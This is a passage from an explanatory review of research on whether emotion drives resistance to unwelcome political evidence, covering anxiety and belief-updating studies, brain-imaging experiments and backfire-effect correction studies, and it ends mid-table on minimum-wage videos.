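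Not every study finds that anxiety opens minds. Suthammanont, Peterson and colleagues made some participants feel threatened and then asked about policies to help racial minorities. Anxious participants supported these policies less, even when the threat had nothing to do with race. The researchers had predicted this because they expected anxious people to rely more on their prejudices, whereas affective intelligence theory implies that they would rely less on existing attitudes. Perhaps anxiety makes people more open mainly to information about danger, which would not reduce prejudice in someone who already sees a minority as a threat.

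### How much bad news it takes

People may eventually stop defending a candidate they like. In 2010, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson reported a simulated election campaign in which voters learned unwelcome things about a candidate they liked. A little bad news made them more supportive, but after enough of it, their support began to fall. The researchers called this point the affective tipping point. *Heart over mind* (Trucharte, Valiente and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the point where motivated reasoning stops and an accuracy motive takes over.

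The pattern can occur without a change of motive. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that a candidate is fit for office, and each bad report is 1.5 times as likely if the candidate is unfit. The first report also provokes the voter into defending the candidate, which doubles the voter's odds that the candidate is fit, but only once.

| Bad reports | No wish | A wish that doubles the odds once | The same wish, ending at the third report |
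|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 54% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 44% | 61% | 44% |

In the third column, the voter's confidence rises and then falls because the wish is outweighed, though it never goes away. If the wish ended, as in the last column, confidence would drop suddenly and the voter would catch up with someone who never had a favourite. A turning point alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a wish that has ended from one that has been outweighed.

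Redlawsk and colleagues also found that voters became more anxious as they approached the tipping point, and suggested that this anxiety might have made them start updating accurately. The anxiety might equally have been a result of the worsening news. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to judge the aunt by one conversation, because someone whose belief strengthens after one table of figures could still change their mind after five.

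Trucharte and colleagues looked for an effect of real anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic. In late 2020, 891 Spanish voters read about politicians who appeared to contradict themselves. For example, the conservative leader Pablo Casado promised in March to be loyal to the government, then called in September for an investigation into its handling of the pandemic. Participants rated how contradictory the politicians' behavior was, read an explanation that made it look more reasonable, and rated it again.

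On average, participants softened their ratings after reading the explanations. When the politician was from the right, left-wing participants softened theirs more than right-wing ones did, but they had more room to because they had started with harsher ratings. Anxiety about the pandemic made no difference to how far people revised their view of right-wing politicians, but people worried about their household finances revised it less. The researchers measured each worry with a single question and did not assign either of them. Still, the result does not support the idea that a frightened population becomes more flexible.

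### Relying on feelings

Which emotion people feel may matter less than whether they treat their feelings as a guide to what is true. In the first study in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), 409 online workers rated their current feelings and then judged the accuracy of 20 social media headlines, half of them false. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants who reported the least negative emotion rated false headlines at about 1.5, and those who reported the most rated them at about 2.5. Positive feelings also went with more belief in false headlines, and the link was about as strong for "excited" as for "scared". Belief in true headlines hardly varied with emotion.

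Martel and colleagues, unlike Weeks, found no meaningful difference between anger and anxiety. Participants who felt hostile responded much like those who felt nervous, both to headlines that suited their party and to headlines that did not.

Some of these participants may have been clicking carelessly. Martel and colleagues argue against this because people who called themselves "attentive" or "alert" were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But careless clicking could produce that pattern too. Someone who picks answers at random will often choose the middle of the scale, which makes them look unusually scared if most people say they are not scared at all, but not unusually attentive. They will also seem to believe false headlines more than people who read them properly.

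The next four experiments, with 3,884 participants in total, avoid this problem by assigning participants instructions on how to think. Some read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and that they should rely on emotion to judge the headlines. Others read the same advice about reason, and in three of the experiments a third group received no advice. On a scale from 1 to 6, belief in false headlines averaged 2.32 with the emotion instructions and 2.20 with no advice. Martel and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase in belief, measured from the bottom of the scale. The instructions had no clear effect on belief in true headlines.

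This small effect came from three of the experiments. The fourth, on a different platform where participants followed the instructions less closely, found no effect. The instructions could also have changed what people thought they were supposed to report. A person told to use their feelings may rate how a headline feels without believing it more. The researchers changed only how much weight participants were meant to give to emotion, so some participants were not necessarily more emotional than others.

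Advising participants to use reason helped no more than giving them no advice. Participants without advice already said they relied on reason a lot, averaging 3.9 out of 5, and the advice raised this only to 4.1. If the nephew tells his aunt to be rational, he is asking her to do something she thinks she is already doing.

### Reactions while people read

Questionnaires before or after a task can miss brief emotions. Halko and colleagues recorded emotions as they happened. In a Finnish laboratory, 62 people each read 32 short statements on subjects such as immigration, taxes and climate policy. Half were true, and the rest were subtly altered versions of true statements. Each statement stayed on the screen for ten seconds while a camera filmed the participant's face and sensors measured heart rate and skin conductance. Participants then rated how trustworthy the statement was, from 0 to 100.

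True statements received an average rating of 57 and false ones 45. More conservative participants gave relatively higher ratings to statements that favoured conservative views. Participants whose faces showed more anger or sadness, as measured by expression-recognition software, trusted the statements more, but a typical increase in either emotion went with a rise of only 1 to 1.5 points. Joy went with less confirmation bias, meaning here that conservatives favoured conservative statements less strongly.

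Anger was associated with more trust in general and had no detectable link to the bias, which does not fit the usual account of angry partisans. One possible reason is that people also frown when they concentrate, and software may classify this as anger. Smiles are also ambiguous. A conservative who smiles at a pro-conservative claim may be amused by how implausible it is, in which case disbelief would cause the smile rather than result from it. Participants who showed more joy also trusted true statements less, so joy did not simply make them better judges.

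Some links were much larger among the most conservative quarter of the participants, but this group had just 16 people. In it, a typical increase in contempt went with almost 10 more points of trust, and a similar increase in fear went with about 4 fewer. The link between fear and distrust conflicts with the idea that anxious people welcome new information.

Halko and colleagues found that measuring people's emotional reactions did not make their judgements of political claims easier to predict. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions based only on whether a statement was true, which side it favoured and how conservative the reader was scored 0.603. Adding facial and bodily measures gave 0.593. An improvement would be expected if emotional reactions were a major part of how people judge political claims.

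### Emotional wording and bad arguments

The person making an argument can also add emotion to it. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether added emotion hides mistakes in reasoning. They took 200 short arguments that each contained a well-known fallacy and had AI language models write 800 versions that were more emotional. One argument was that ferrets must be wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a description of ferrets darting playfully around the room, which makes the conclusion more appealing but doesn't fix the reasoning.

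Readers were worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Their score, which combines how many fallacies they caught with how often their labels were right, fell by about 14.5% on average. The share of arguments they labelled as fallacious at all fell from 91% to 86%. Replacing neutral words with loaded ones reduced performance more than adding a story or a vivid picture did.

However, the emotional versions were barely more convincing, by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ.) Most arguments in the study received the lowest possible rating, so readers often rejected a bad argument even when they could not say exactly what was wrong with it.

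It is also uncertain whether emotion caused the extra mistakes. Readers reported no emotional response to almost half the arguments, and loaded words may simply make a sentence harder to follow. Some of the readers' "mistakes" may also have been correct answers, because rewriting an argument could remove its fallacy. In a check of all the models and rewriting methods, the original fallacy survived in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then kept the more reliable models and methods, but a few of the final versions may still have lost their fallacy.

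Readers who felt enjoyment identified fallacies best, scoring 0.53, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing, 0.34 for those who felt sad and 0.28 for those who felt afraid. The difference between enjoyment and no emotion could be due to chance. Because the readers' feelings were not assigned, the low scores for fear may also reflect the kinds of arguments that frightened people or the kinds of people who were easily frightened.

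### Climate sceptics who were not upset

All these studies assume that unwelcome evidence arouses emotion. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) expected the same in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. They recruited 1,000 Americans who were sceptical about climate change and analysed the answers of 935. Two thirds read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, and the rest read about space exploration or education.

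The articles increased sceptics' belief that climate change is serious by 0.23 standard deviations. If beliefs were normally distributed, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The articles had no overall effect on sceptics' support for climate policies, willingness to change their own behaviour, or donations. Among other participants asked to predict the results, climate advocates expected the articles to have practically no effect on sceptics, while sceptics expected their fellow sceptics to become more opposed by about half a standard deviation.

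The articles had no significant effect on positive or negative emotions in the whole group. Strong sceptics, however, reported slightly more negative feelings relative to positive ones, and they also updated less. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that the lack of strong negative emotion may have allowed the others to update. That is possible, but a firm prior belief could make someone both more annoyed by an article and less persuaded by it. The researchers asked about emotions at the end of the survey, after questions about climate change and a donation decision, so any brief irritation might have passed by then.

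The study does show that people can hear unwelcome evidence on a divisive subject without getting very upset. Both sides expected sceptics to react worse than they did. If the nephew expects his aunt to lose her temper, he may never show her the figures.

### Learning to accept discomfort

In *Motivated Political Reasoning* (2025), Kiil tested the theory that people reject facts to relieve discomfort. The study used three samples totaling 4,186 Danish adults. The facts were about immigration, which has divided Danish politics for years.

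Kiil expected a smaller gap between belief in welcome and unwelcome facts among people who practise emotional acceptance, which means not trying to escape an unpleasant feeling. Kiil expected a larger gap among people who often use reappraisal, because Kiil counts disbelieving an unwelcome fact as a form of reappraisal.

The first sample, of 1,254 people, judged four widely discussed claims about immigration, two of them true. One true claim was that non-western immigration costs the Danish state about 33 billion kroner a year. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in welcome claims was about 31 points higher than belief in unwelcome ones. People who said they could accept painful feelings had just as large a gap as everyone else.

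But each claim came with a note saying that politicians on the left or the right had made it, so participants had a good reason to distrust the unwelcome ones. In the second study, 1,314 people saw only true and unwelcome facts, all from the national statistics office and illustrated with graphs. This time, people at the top of the acceptance scale believed the facts about 12 points more than people at the bottom, while reappraisal made no difference.

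This study also included an experiment in which participants judged two facts, listened to a three-and-a-half-minute recording, and then judged two more facts. Some heard an exercise in finding an unpleasant sensation in the body, paying attention to it and no longer struggling against it. Others heard a recording that encouraged their minds to wander. The exercise raised emotional acceptance by 6 points out of 100 but did not change belief.

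The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If acceptance caused the whole 12-point difference between people at the top and bottom of the scale, raising it by 6 points should increase belief by only 0.06 × 12, or 0.7 points, but with two groups of about 650 people, the margin of error is around 3 points. This calculation is rough because the two acceptance scales differed, but it suggests that the recording was too weak to test whether a lasting change in how people handle discomfort would matter. The experiment does show that a quick exercise before an argument is unlikely to achieve much.

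The third study, with 1,618 people, was meant to explain why the first two produced different results on acceptance. Kiil randomly attributed the facts to politicians or to the statistics office, and included welcome facts as well as unwelcome ones. The gap between welcome and unwelcome facts was 24 points. Acceptance was unrelated to this gap for either source, so the link in the second study may have been due to chance.

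People who used more reappraisal had a smaller gap, the reverse of what Kiil had predicted. Across both sources, the gap differed by about 7 or 8 points between the top and bottom of the reappraisal scale. Kiil had not planned this analysis in advance, and the second study had found no such link, so the result needs to be replicated. But it makes sense if reappraisal can also make a fact less painful without denying it. The aunt could tell herself that gun laws also prevent suicides, which would make the homicide figures less painful and leave her no need to dispute them.

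That possibility also limits what the studies can rule out. Kiil notes that people may soothe themselves by deciding a fact is unimportant, which questions about whether it is true would not detect. The results cover only one issue in one country. Even so, three large samples gave no consistent support to a theory that many researchers had taken for granted. Several brain imaging studies have been cited in its favour, but they do not test whether people who handle their emotions differently believe different facts.

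### Self-affirmation

Reminding people of something else they value about themselves can also make unwelcome evidence less threatening. In a typical self-affirmation exercise, people write about one of their values, such as friendship or creativity, before they read the evidence. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people need to see themselves as good and capable overall. On this view, being wrong about gun laws is less threatening to someone whose self-respect is secure for other reasons.

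In 2000, Cohen, Aronson and Steele reported that people who had affirmed an important value were more open to evidence against their view of the death penalty. Studies in 2007 and 2010 found that self-affirmation made people less partisan or more flexible in political disputes. These early results were the best experimental evidence that people resist opposing arguments because they need to protect their self-worth.

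Larger studies have not confirmed this. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues brought together work by several research teams on outcomes such as political attitudes and factual beliefs, and found no consistent effect. The exercises may be too weak to make anyone feel more secure, or they may work only under conditions that the early studies happened to meet. Or a threatened self-image may not be the main reason people resist political evidence.

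There is therefore little evidence that calming people down makes them accept facts. Anger seems to make some political judgements more partisan, and people told to trust their feelings may believe slightly more false headlines, but neither finding shows that a calmer aunt would give the homicide figures more weight. Calming her might still keep her in the conversation long enough to read them, but these experiments could not detect that benefit.

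## Brain imaging of people facing counterarguments

Questionnaires and cameras may miss some emotions, so some neuroscientists have scanned people's brains while they read things that clash with their political views. Brain scans do not measure emotion directly either, although popular articles have presented the results as proof that political bias comes from emotion.

### What a brain scan measures

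Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the supply of oxygen to different parts of the brain, which changes with their activity. Researchers usually work by subtraction, as *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains. They scan people during the task of interest and a control task, then look for places where the oxygen supply differs. If the aunt read arguments against gun laws and then arguments against multivitamins, fMRI could show where her brain was more active during the gun arguments, but not what she was thinking or feeling.

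Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called reverse inference. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. But an active amygdala does not prove that someone is afraid, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. The insula, which receives signals about the state of the body, is even less specific. When a writer in the New York Times used insula activity to argue that people love their iPhones, Poldrack (2011) and other neuroscientists replied that as many as a third of all brain imaging studies find activity there.

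Suppose the insula is active in 60% of tasks that upset people and 30% of tasks that do not. By Bayes' rule, seeing it active doubles the odds that a task was upsetting, so someone who thought this was 50% likely should now think it 67% likely. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls it "overly pessimistic" to reject every inference from brain activity to a mental state (a "reverse inference"). But the same article describes how researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until others showed that effort activates it even without conflict.

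### Partisans in the 2004 election

Westen and colleagues (2006), in *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, scanned the brains of 30 committed partisans during the US presidential campaign between George W. Bush and John Kerry. All were men, according to Shermer in *The Political Brain*. The participants read about politicians whose words and actions seemed to conflict, and rated how contradictory each politician had been. Democrats readily saw the contradictions in Bush's statements but not in Kerry's, while Republicans saw them in Kerry's but not in Bush's, as a figure reproduced by Bownds (2006) shows. The two groups agreed about politically neutral people.

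When participants judged their own candidate, several regions that researchers associate with emotion, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, were more active. Regions that earlier studies had linked to unemotional reasoning or deliberate control of emotion were not more active. Westen and colleagues concluded that motivated reasoning is a form of unconscious emotion regulation and differs in kind from reasoning about matters in which people have no emotional stake. *Partisans May Hear State of the Union Speech Differently*, a 2006 Emory University press release, put it more simply, saying that the reasoning parts of the brain "stayed dull" while "emotional hot spots lit up".

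The lack of activity in brain regions associated with reasoning is weaker evidence than the press release suggests. Participants also had to reason about the neutral people, so subtracting one condition from the other removes any reasoning activity common to both. The result is compatible with a Democrat reasoning about Kerry as much as about anyone else.

The insula result has a different problem. Patterson and colleagues explain that it came from comparing the moment when participants read about a contradiction with a later moment when they read something that excused it. These moments differ in more than unpleasantness, since the first presents a puzzle and the second a solution. After the excuse, the ventral striatum also became active, which Westen took as a sign that partisans were rewarding themselves. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, he calls biased judgements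 "doubly reinforcing" because they remove a bad feeling and bring a good one. Both parts of this explanation rely on reverse inference, because they infer a feeling from activity in a brain region.

### Forty liberals and their beliefs

Westen's participants judged politicians and did not have to reconsider an opinion. Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016) measured belief change directly in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*. They chose 40 strongly liberal adults from the Los Angeles area who each firmly agreed with at least eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". In the scanner, participants read each statement, then five short counterarguments for ten seconds each, and then rated their belief again from 1 to 7.

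Belief fell by an average of 1.28 points for non-political statements but only 0.31 points for political ones. About seven weeks later, among the 34 people who answered a follow-up, belief was still 0.75 points below its starting level for non-political statements and 0.20 points below for political ones. So even political beliefs moved slightly in the direction of the arguments. Some of the counterarguments were exaggerated or false, and after the scan participants received a packet correcting these, so it is odd that so much of the change lasted, though perhaps few participants read the packet.

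Something other than the arguments may have caused part of both drops. Everyone started at 6 or 7, so ratings had far more room to fall than to rise. The cursor in the scanner also began in the middle of the scale, where a hurried participant might leave it. Kaplan and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the arguments. However, Kossowska and Knorr describe similar experiments in Poland, done without a scanner, in *Facts Won't Save Us* (2026). People in those experiments who did an unrelated task instead of reading counterarguments hardly changed their ratings.

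The gap between political and non-political beliefs is also hard to interpret. "Abortion should be legal" expresses an attitude that facts alone cannot settle, whereas the statement about Edison is either true or false. Kaplan and colleagues add that their participants probably knew more about the political issues and had already heard many of the objections. They also cannot rule out that the non-political counterarguments were better.

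The default mode network was more active when participants read political counterarguments than when they read non-political ones. This set of connected brain regions is active when people think about themselves, recall memories or let their minds wander. Mind-wandering is an unlikely explanation, because participants took slightly longer to read the political counterarguments. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that political challenges make people turn inward and think about who they are. They also acknowledge that the network helps with memory, so a liberal who was calmly recalling a good reply might show the same activity.

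A separate result suggests a role for emotion. People who changed their minds more had less activity in the amygdala and in one part of the insula while they read counterarguments. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.35, so activity in each region accounts for about an eighth of the variation in belief change between people.

These correlations have several weaknesses:

- Political beliefs had barely moved, so Kaplan and colleagues used change in non-political beliefs alone. The correlations therefore concern people who gave up the idea that Edison invented the light bulb, not people who refused to give up their politics.
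- Neither region was more active for political than for non-political counterarguments, although participants resisted the political ones far more.
- With 40 people, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6.
- The researchers tested four regions, and neither result would survive the usual correction for running four tests.

In USC Dornsife's news item *Which brain networks respond when someone sticks to a belief?*, Kaplan says cautiously that the activity "may relate to how we feel" when we encounter opposing evidence. A picture caption on the same page, worded less carefully, states that the amygdala tends to become active when people resist changing a political belief.

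Even if the correlations are real, distrust could explain the one involving the amygdala. Kaplan and colleagues note that people with amygdala damage trust strangers more, and that the amygdala responds to faces that look untrustworthy. Participants who found the counterarguments less credible also changed their minds less. Someone who doubts the source of a counterargument might therefore show the same amygdala activity as someone who is upset by the evidence.

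### The Polish replication

A team that included Małgorzata Kossowska, a psychologist at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, registered its plan and then repeated the experiment outside the United States. *Neural correlates of belief change in political and non-political domains* (2026) reports the results for 43 people with firm left-wing views. Participants again resisted changing their political beliefs and were more willing to revise non-political ones. Political counterarguments again produced more activity in the default mode network. But belief change did not correlate with activity in the insula or the amygdala.

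With 43 people, the Polish study had about a 36% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.35. If there is no correlation, the chance of finding nothing was 95%. Its null result is therefore about 2.6 times as likely if there is no correlation as if the correlation is 0.35, which is a good reason to doubt the correlation but not to dismiss it.

The replication weakens the emotional explanation more than the idea that people protect their identity. The emotional explanation depended on correlations that failed to reappear, and the comparison between political and non-political beliefs had never supported it. The identity explanation rests on the default mode network, which responded in the same way in both countries. The replication confirms this activity but doesn't establish what it means. Left-wing Poles may also know the standard objections to their political views and search their memories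 for replies. Kossowska and Knorr write that challenges to political beliefs can feel like a threat to the self, but the scans could look the same even if participants did not feel threatened.

Researchers have interpreted activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, in several ways. In both studies, this region was more active when people resisted changing a belief. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it was dampening unpleasant feelings, while Kossowska and Knorr describe it as maintaining the sense of self. Kim, Park and Young (2020) list it among the regions people use to think about other people's minds, so perhaps participants were picturing the sort of person who would make such an argument.

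*Neural mechanisms of cognitive conflict* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah showed true and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to 29 people who favoured vaccination. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more active when participants went against their general view by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The researchers had expected claims that clashed with people's attitudes to activate the amygdala, but found no such effect. They suggest that the claims may have been too familiar or not upsetting enough.

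Unpleasant feelings may even be associated with more belief change. Chu, Chien and Hsieh (2026), in *Neural Signatures and Personality Predictors of Belief Updating on Controversial Issues*, scanned 87 people who watched 80 minutes of video for and against nuclear power. Both kinds of video moved beliefs in the expected direction. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about negative feelings seem to have changed their beliefs more after the opposing videos, while those with a strong need for definite answers seem to have changed theirs less.

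None of this proves that participants were calm, because an inactive amygdala does not rule out fear any more than an active one shows it. The failure to find a correlation does fit with Kiil's Danish surveys, though.

### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Most of these studies also have the identification problem, since a Democrat may excuse Kerry's contradictions simply because they already think he is honest. Kim and colleagues argue that some apparent motivated reasoning in brain scans is compatible with Bayesian reasoning from strong prior beliefs, though they think other cases are not.

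Lois, Tsakas and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking politically motivated reasoning in the brain*, designed a study to separate the two. They scanned 41 Germans, of whom 26 favoured a welcoming migration policy and 15 wanted stricter controls. Their method resembled Thaler's, with questions about the percentage of crimes that foreigners commit in various German cities. But each message that the true figure was higher or lower came from a member of the participant's own camp or the other one. The researchers compared participants' trust in the messages with the trust an unbiased Bayesian would have.

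Both groups put too much trust in messages that suited their views or came from their own side. Dolan (2024) reports in *Neuroscientists uncover brain mechanisms underlying political myside bias* that the brain's response to a message predicted the bias that followed. Regions linked to reward were more active when people endorsed welcome messages. Unwelcome messages produced more activity in the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate, which Lois and colleagues associate with detecting errors.

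This study is the best imaging evidence that what people wish were true affects how they judge political facts, because its design accounts for their prior beliefs. It does little to show whether wishes have this effect through emotion. Kaplan and colleagues treated activity in the anterior insula as a sign of feeling, whereas Lois and colleagues treat it as a sign that a message did not match what the person expected, which can happen without emotion.

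Some resistance may come from how people weigh information rather than how it makes them feel. Kappes and Sharot found that people adjusted their confidence according to how strongly others agreed with them, but not how strongly others disagreed. A region in the middle of the frontal cortex was also less sensitive to the strength of opposing opinions than of agreeing ones. If the aunt weighs opinions this way, a mild doubt and a firm objection from her nephew would have nearly the same effect on her, whatever her mood.

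### Small and one-sided samples

Scanning is expensive, so imaging studies tend to be small. *Do Political and Economic Choices Rely on Common Neural Substrates?* reviewed seven imaging studies of politics, including Westen's, that together had only 187 participants. Small studies can easily miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, used scans of 928 Dutch people to check two earlier findings about conservatives' brains. They confirmed that conservatives have a slightly larger amygdala but found no consistent evidence for a smaller anterior cingulate.

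Kaplan's participants were all liberals, and the Polish participants were all left-wing. The vaccine study was supposed to include both sides, but only ten people who opposed vaccination provided usable scans, too few to analyse. Kossowska and Knorr's experiments outside the scanner covered the whole political range, and people at both extremes changed their beliefs less than moderates did. This suggests that stubbornness is not limited to the left, but it does not show that right-wing brains would respond in the same way. Lois and colleagues found similar biases and brain activity in their two camps, but a comparison of 26 people with 15 would reliably detect only a very large difference.

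## Survey experiments with corrections and civil arguments

Survey experiments avoid small, one-sided samples because thousands of people from the left and the right can take part online. Researchers randomly assign some of them to read a correction of a false claim or an argument about a policy. The others read nothing or a placebo text on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same questions about their beliefs or attitudes. Any difference between the groups' answers comes from the text or from chance.

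Nobody can measure the effect on the aunt alone, because she cannot both read her nephew's figures and not read them. An experiment can only estimate the average effect on people like her, so, as Guess and Coppock point out, it can prove that backfire happens but not that it never does. Suppose 100 supporters of gun control read evidence against it. If 80 of them become 5 points less supportive and 20 become 5 points more supportive, average support falls by 3 points, which doesn't reveal that the evidence backfired for 20 of them. If average support rises, the evidence must have backfired for at least some people.

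### Conservatives and the weapons in Iraq

Researchers noticed backfire long before it had that name. Guess and Coppock trace it to a 1944 study of voters, which mentions "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. An experiment about Iraq later made the effect famous.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion and no active programme to make them. All then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

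Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. The backfire was also statistically significant when Nyhan and Reifler used the full five-point agreement scale. Still, most of the gap among conservatives would have disappeared if three of those who read the correction had answered differently.

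The wording of the question may have contributed too. A reader might think there is a 40% chance that Iraq had no weapons, a 30% chance that it had weapons but hid or destroyed them, and a 30% chance that it had weapons and American troops found them. The reader then learns that nobody found any, which rules out the last possibility. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Iraq had weapons falls from 60% to 43%. But the question asked whether Iraq had weapons and hid or destroyed them, and the chance of that rises from 30% to 43%. This reader has revised their beliefs in line with the evidence but would still count as a case of backfire. The correction also made other claims, but a student who trusted the president might have accepted only that nobody had found weapons.

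Nyhan and Reifler doubt that distrust of the media explains the result, because students who distrusted the story should have ignored the correction instead of moving the other way. Their argument works only if people learn nothing from a source they distrust. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which some participants had reason to be sceptical of a correction about a government deficit. One of them reasoned that since "they" denied that a sports arena had caused the deficit, the arena probably had. Backfire appeared in such written answers, but not on rating scales.

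In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran further experiments with 197 students. They asked a simpler question about Iraq's weapons, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the war may have become less important to conservatives, or that the government had stopped using the weapons to justify it. Conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem still seemed to resist the correction, but only eight students to the right of centre gave that answer.

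A correction backfired again when it addressed the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 67% of those who saw the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who did not see it. Another experiment corrected a false claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. Conservatives and moderates accepted the correction, while liberals did not clearly respond to it. Whether a story was attributed to the New York Times or Fox News made no detectable difference.

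Nyhan and Reifler concluded only that corrections can sometimes strengthen false beliefs. Nyhan later described how others exaggerated the finding. ABC News, for example, reported in 2010 that people respond to facts that contradict their beliefs by ignoring or twisting them. Such summaries did not account for the three experiments, out of five, in which no correction backfired.

### Fifty-two issues without backfire

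Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for backfire on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and corrections on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where backfire should have been most likely, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the misleading statements came from politicians of both parties, and corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

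In an interview with Poynter (2016), the researchers said that people are "extra happy" to accept a correction when it contradicts the other side. A directional motive could explain this pattern, but so could a prior belief that the other side's politicians often lie.

Other attempts to reproduce backfire have also failed. In 2015, Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a myth about the flu vaccine made people who worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) recounts that Haglin used the same methods and questions in 2017 and found no such effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes another failed replication, even though the researchers had added a type of correction that should have made backfire more likely. Guess and Coppock note that in Redlawsk's simulated election, the rise in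 support after a little bad news was too small to distinguish from zero.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. Fact-checks have made people's beliefs more accurate in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nyhan adds that the effects are smaller for real political disputes, and that the published average may be too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

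### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Backfire is rare, and measurement error may explain why early studies reported it. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of single-question measures but only 8% of measures that combined several questions. A hurried click or a passing doubt can change the answer to one question, but such variations partly cancel out over several.

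Reported backfires also occurred almost entirely in subgroups, which were Republicans in one study, people with a low opinion of vaccines in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in a third. A researcher who looks at enough subgroups will eventually find one whose beliefs moved away from the correction by chance.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how much people's answers vary without a correction. In two experiments, 388 and 532 participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims included a misconception about the gender pay gap and the idea that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. About half the participants saw a correction after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

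In the first experiment, about 13% of ratings rose by at least two points after a correction, compared with 24% among people who saw no correction. The increases after a correction alone are therefore not evidence of backfire.

This can happen even if no correction backfires. Suppose everyone's real belief in a claim is 3, but each answer is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If they answer twice, the second answer will be at least two points higher in 6 of the 25 possible combinations, or 24%. Now suppose a correction between the two answers lowers everyone's real belief to 2, so that the second answer is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The second answer will still be at least two points higher in 3 of the 25 combinations, so the correction will seem to have backfired for 12% of people even though it lowered everyone's real belief.

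Real answers might not vary in this way, but the pattern across claims suggests that something similar happened. Apparent backfire was most common for claims on which people gave inconsistent answers even without a correction. This inconsistency accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Backfire was no more common for claims that people considered important or believed strongly, as it should have been if people were defending their worldview. Some of the inconsistency may come from people who had never formed a view about Marmite, so that their beliefs varied along with their answers.

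Another theory attributes backfire to familiarity rather than threatened beliefs. Telling people that apricot seeds do not cure cancer repeats the link between the seeds and cancer, which might make the claim feel familiar and therefore true. The first evidence for this came from an unpublished study of a flyer about the flu vaccine. A later analysis of ten studies found that repeating a false claim within a correction did not significantly change how well the correction worked. The nephew can therefore name the claim he is disputing without much fear of strengthening it.

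### Civil arguments about guns and wages

The aunt and her nephew disagree about a policy as well as a fact. Guess and Coppock studied nearly the same dispute with a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. They began about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016, when the country was arguing about gun laws. Some participants saw graphs from an invented research article supporting gun control, others saw graphs opposing it, and the rest saw none.

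Among people who already supported stricter gun laws, 93% of those who saw no graphs still supported them. The graphs against gun control lowered this share by 8 percentage points. The same graphs lowered support among opponents by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. People in the aunt's position therefore responded most clearly to evidence like her nephew's, at a time when feelings about guns were probably strong. However, Guess and Coppock had not planned this analysis, and a combined measure of support for four specific gun policies hardly changed in any group.

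In another experiment, 1,170 online workers watched two short videos about the minimum wage, or two placebo videos. Guess and Coppock compared the effect of two videos in favour of raising it with the effect of two against:

| Starting view | Difference in support for a rise (scale of 1 to 7) | Difference in preferred hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 0.90 | $1.30 |
| Moderates | 1.21 | $2.44 |
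| Proponents | 0.83 | $3.10 |

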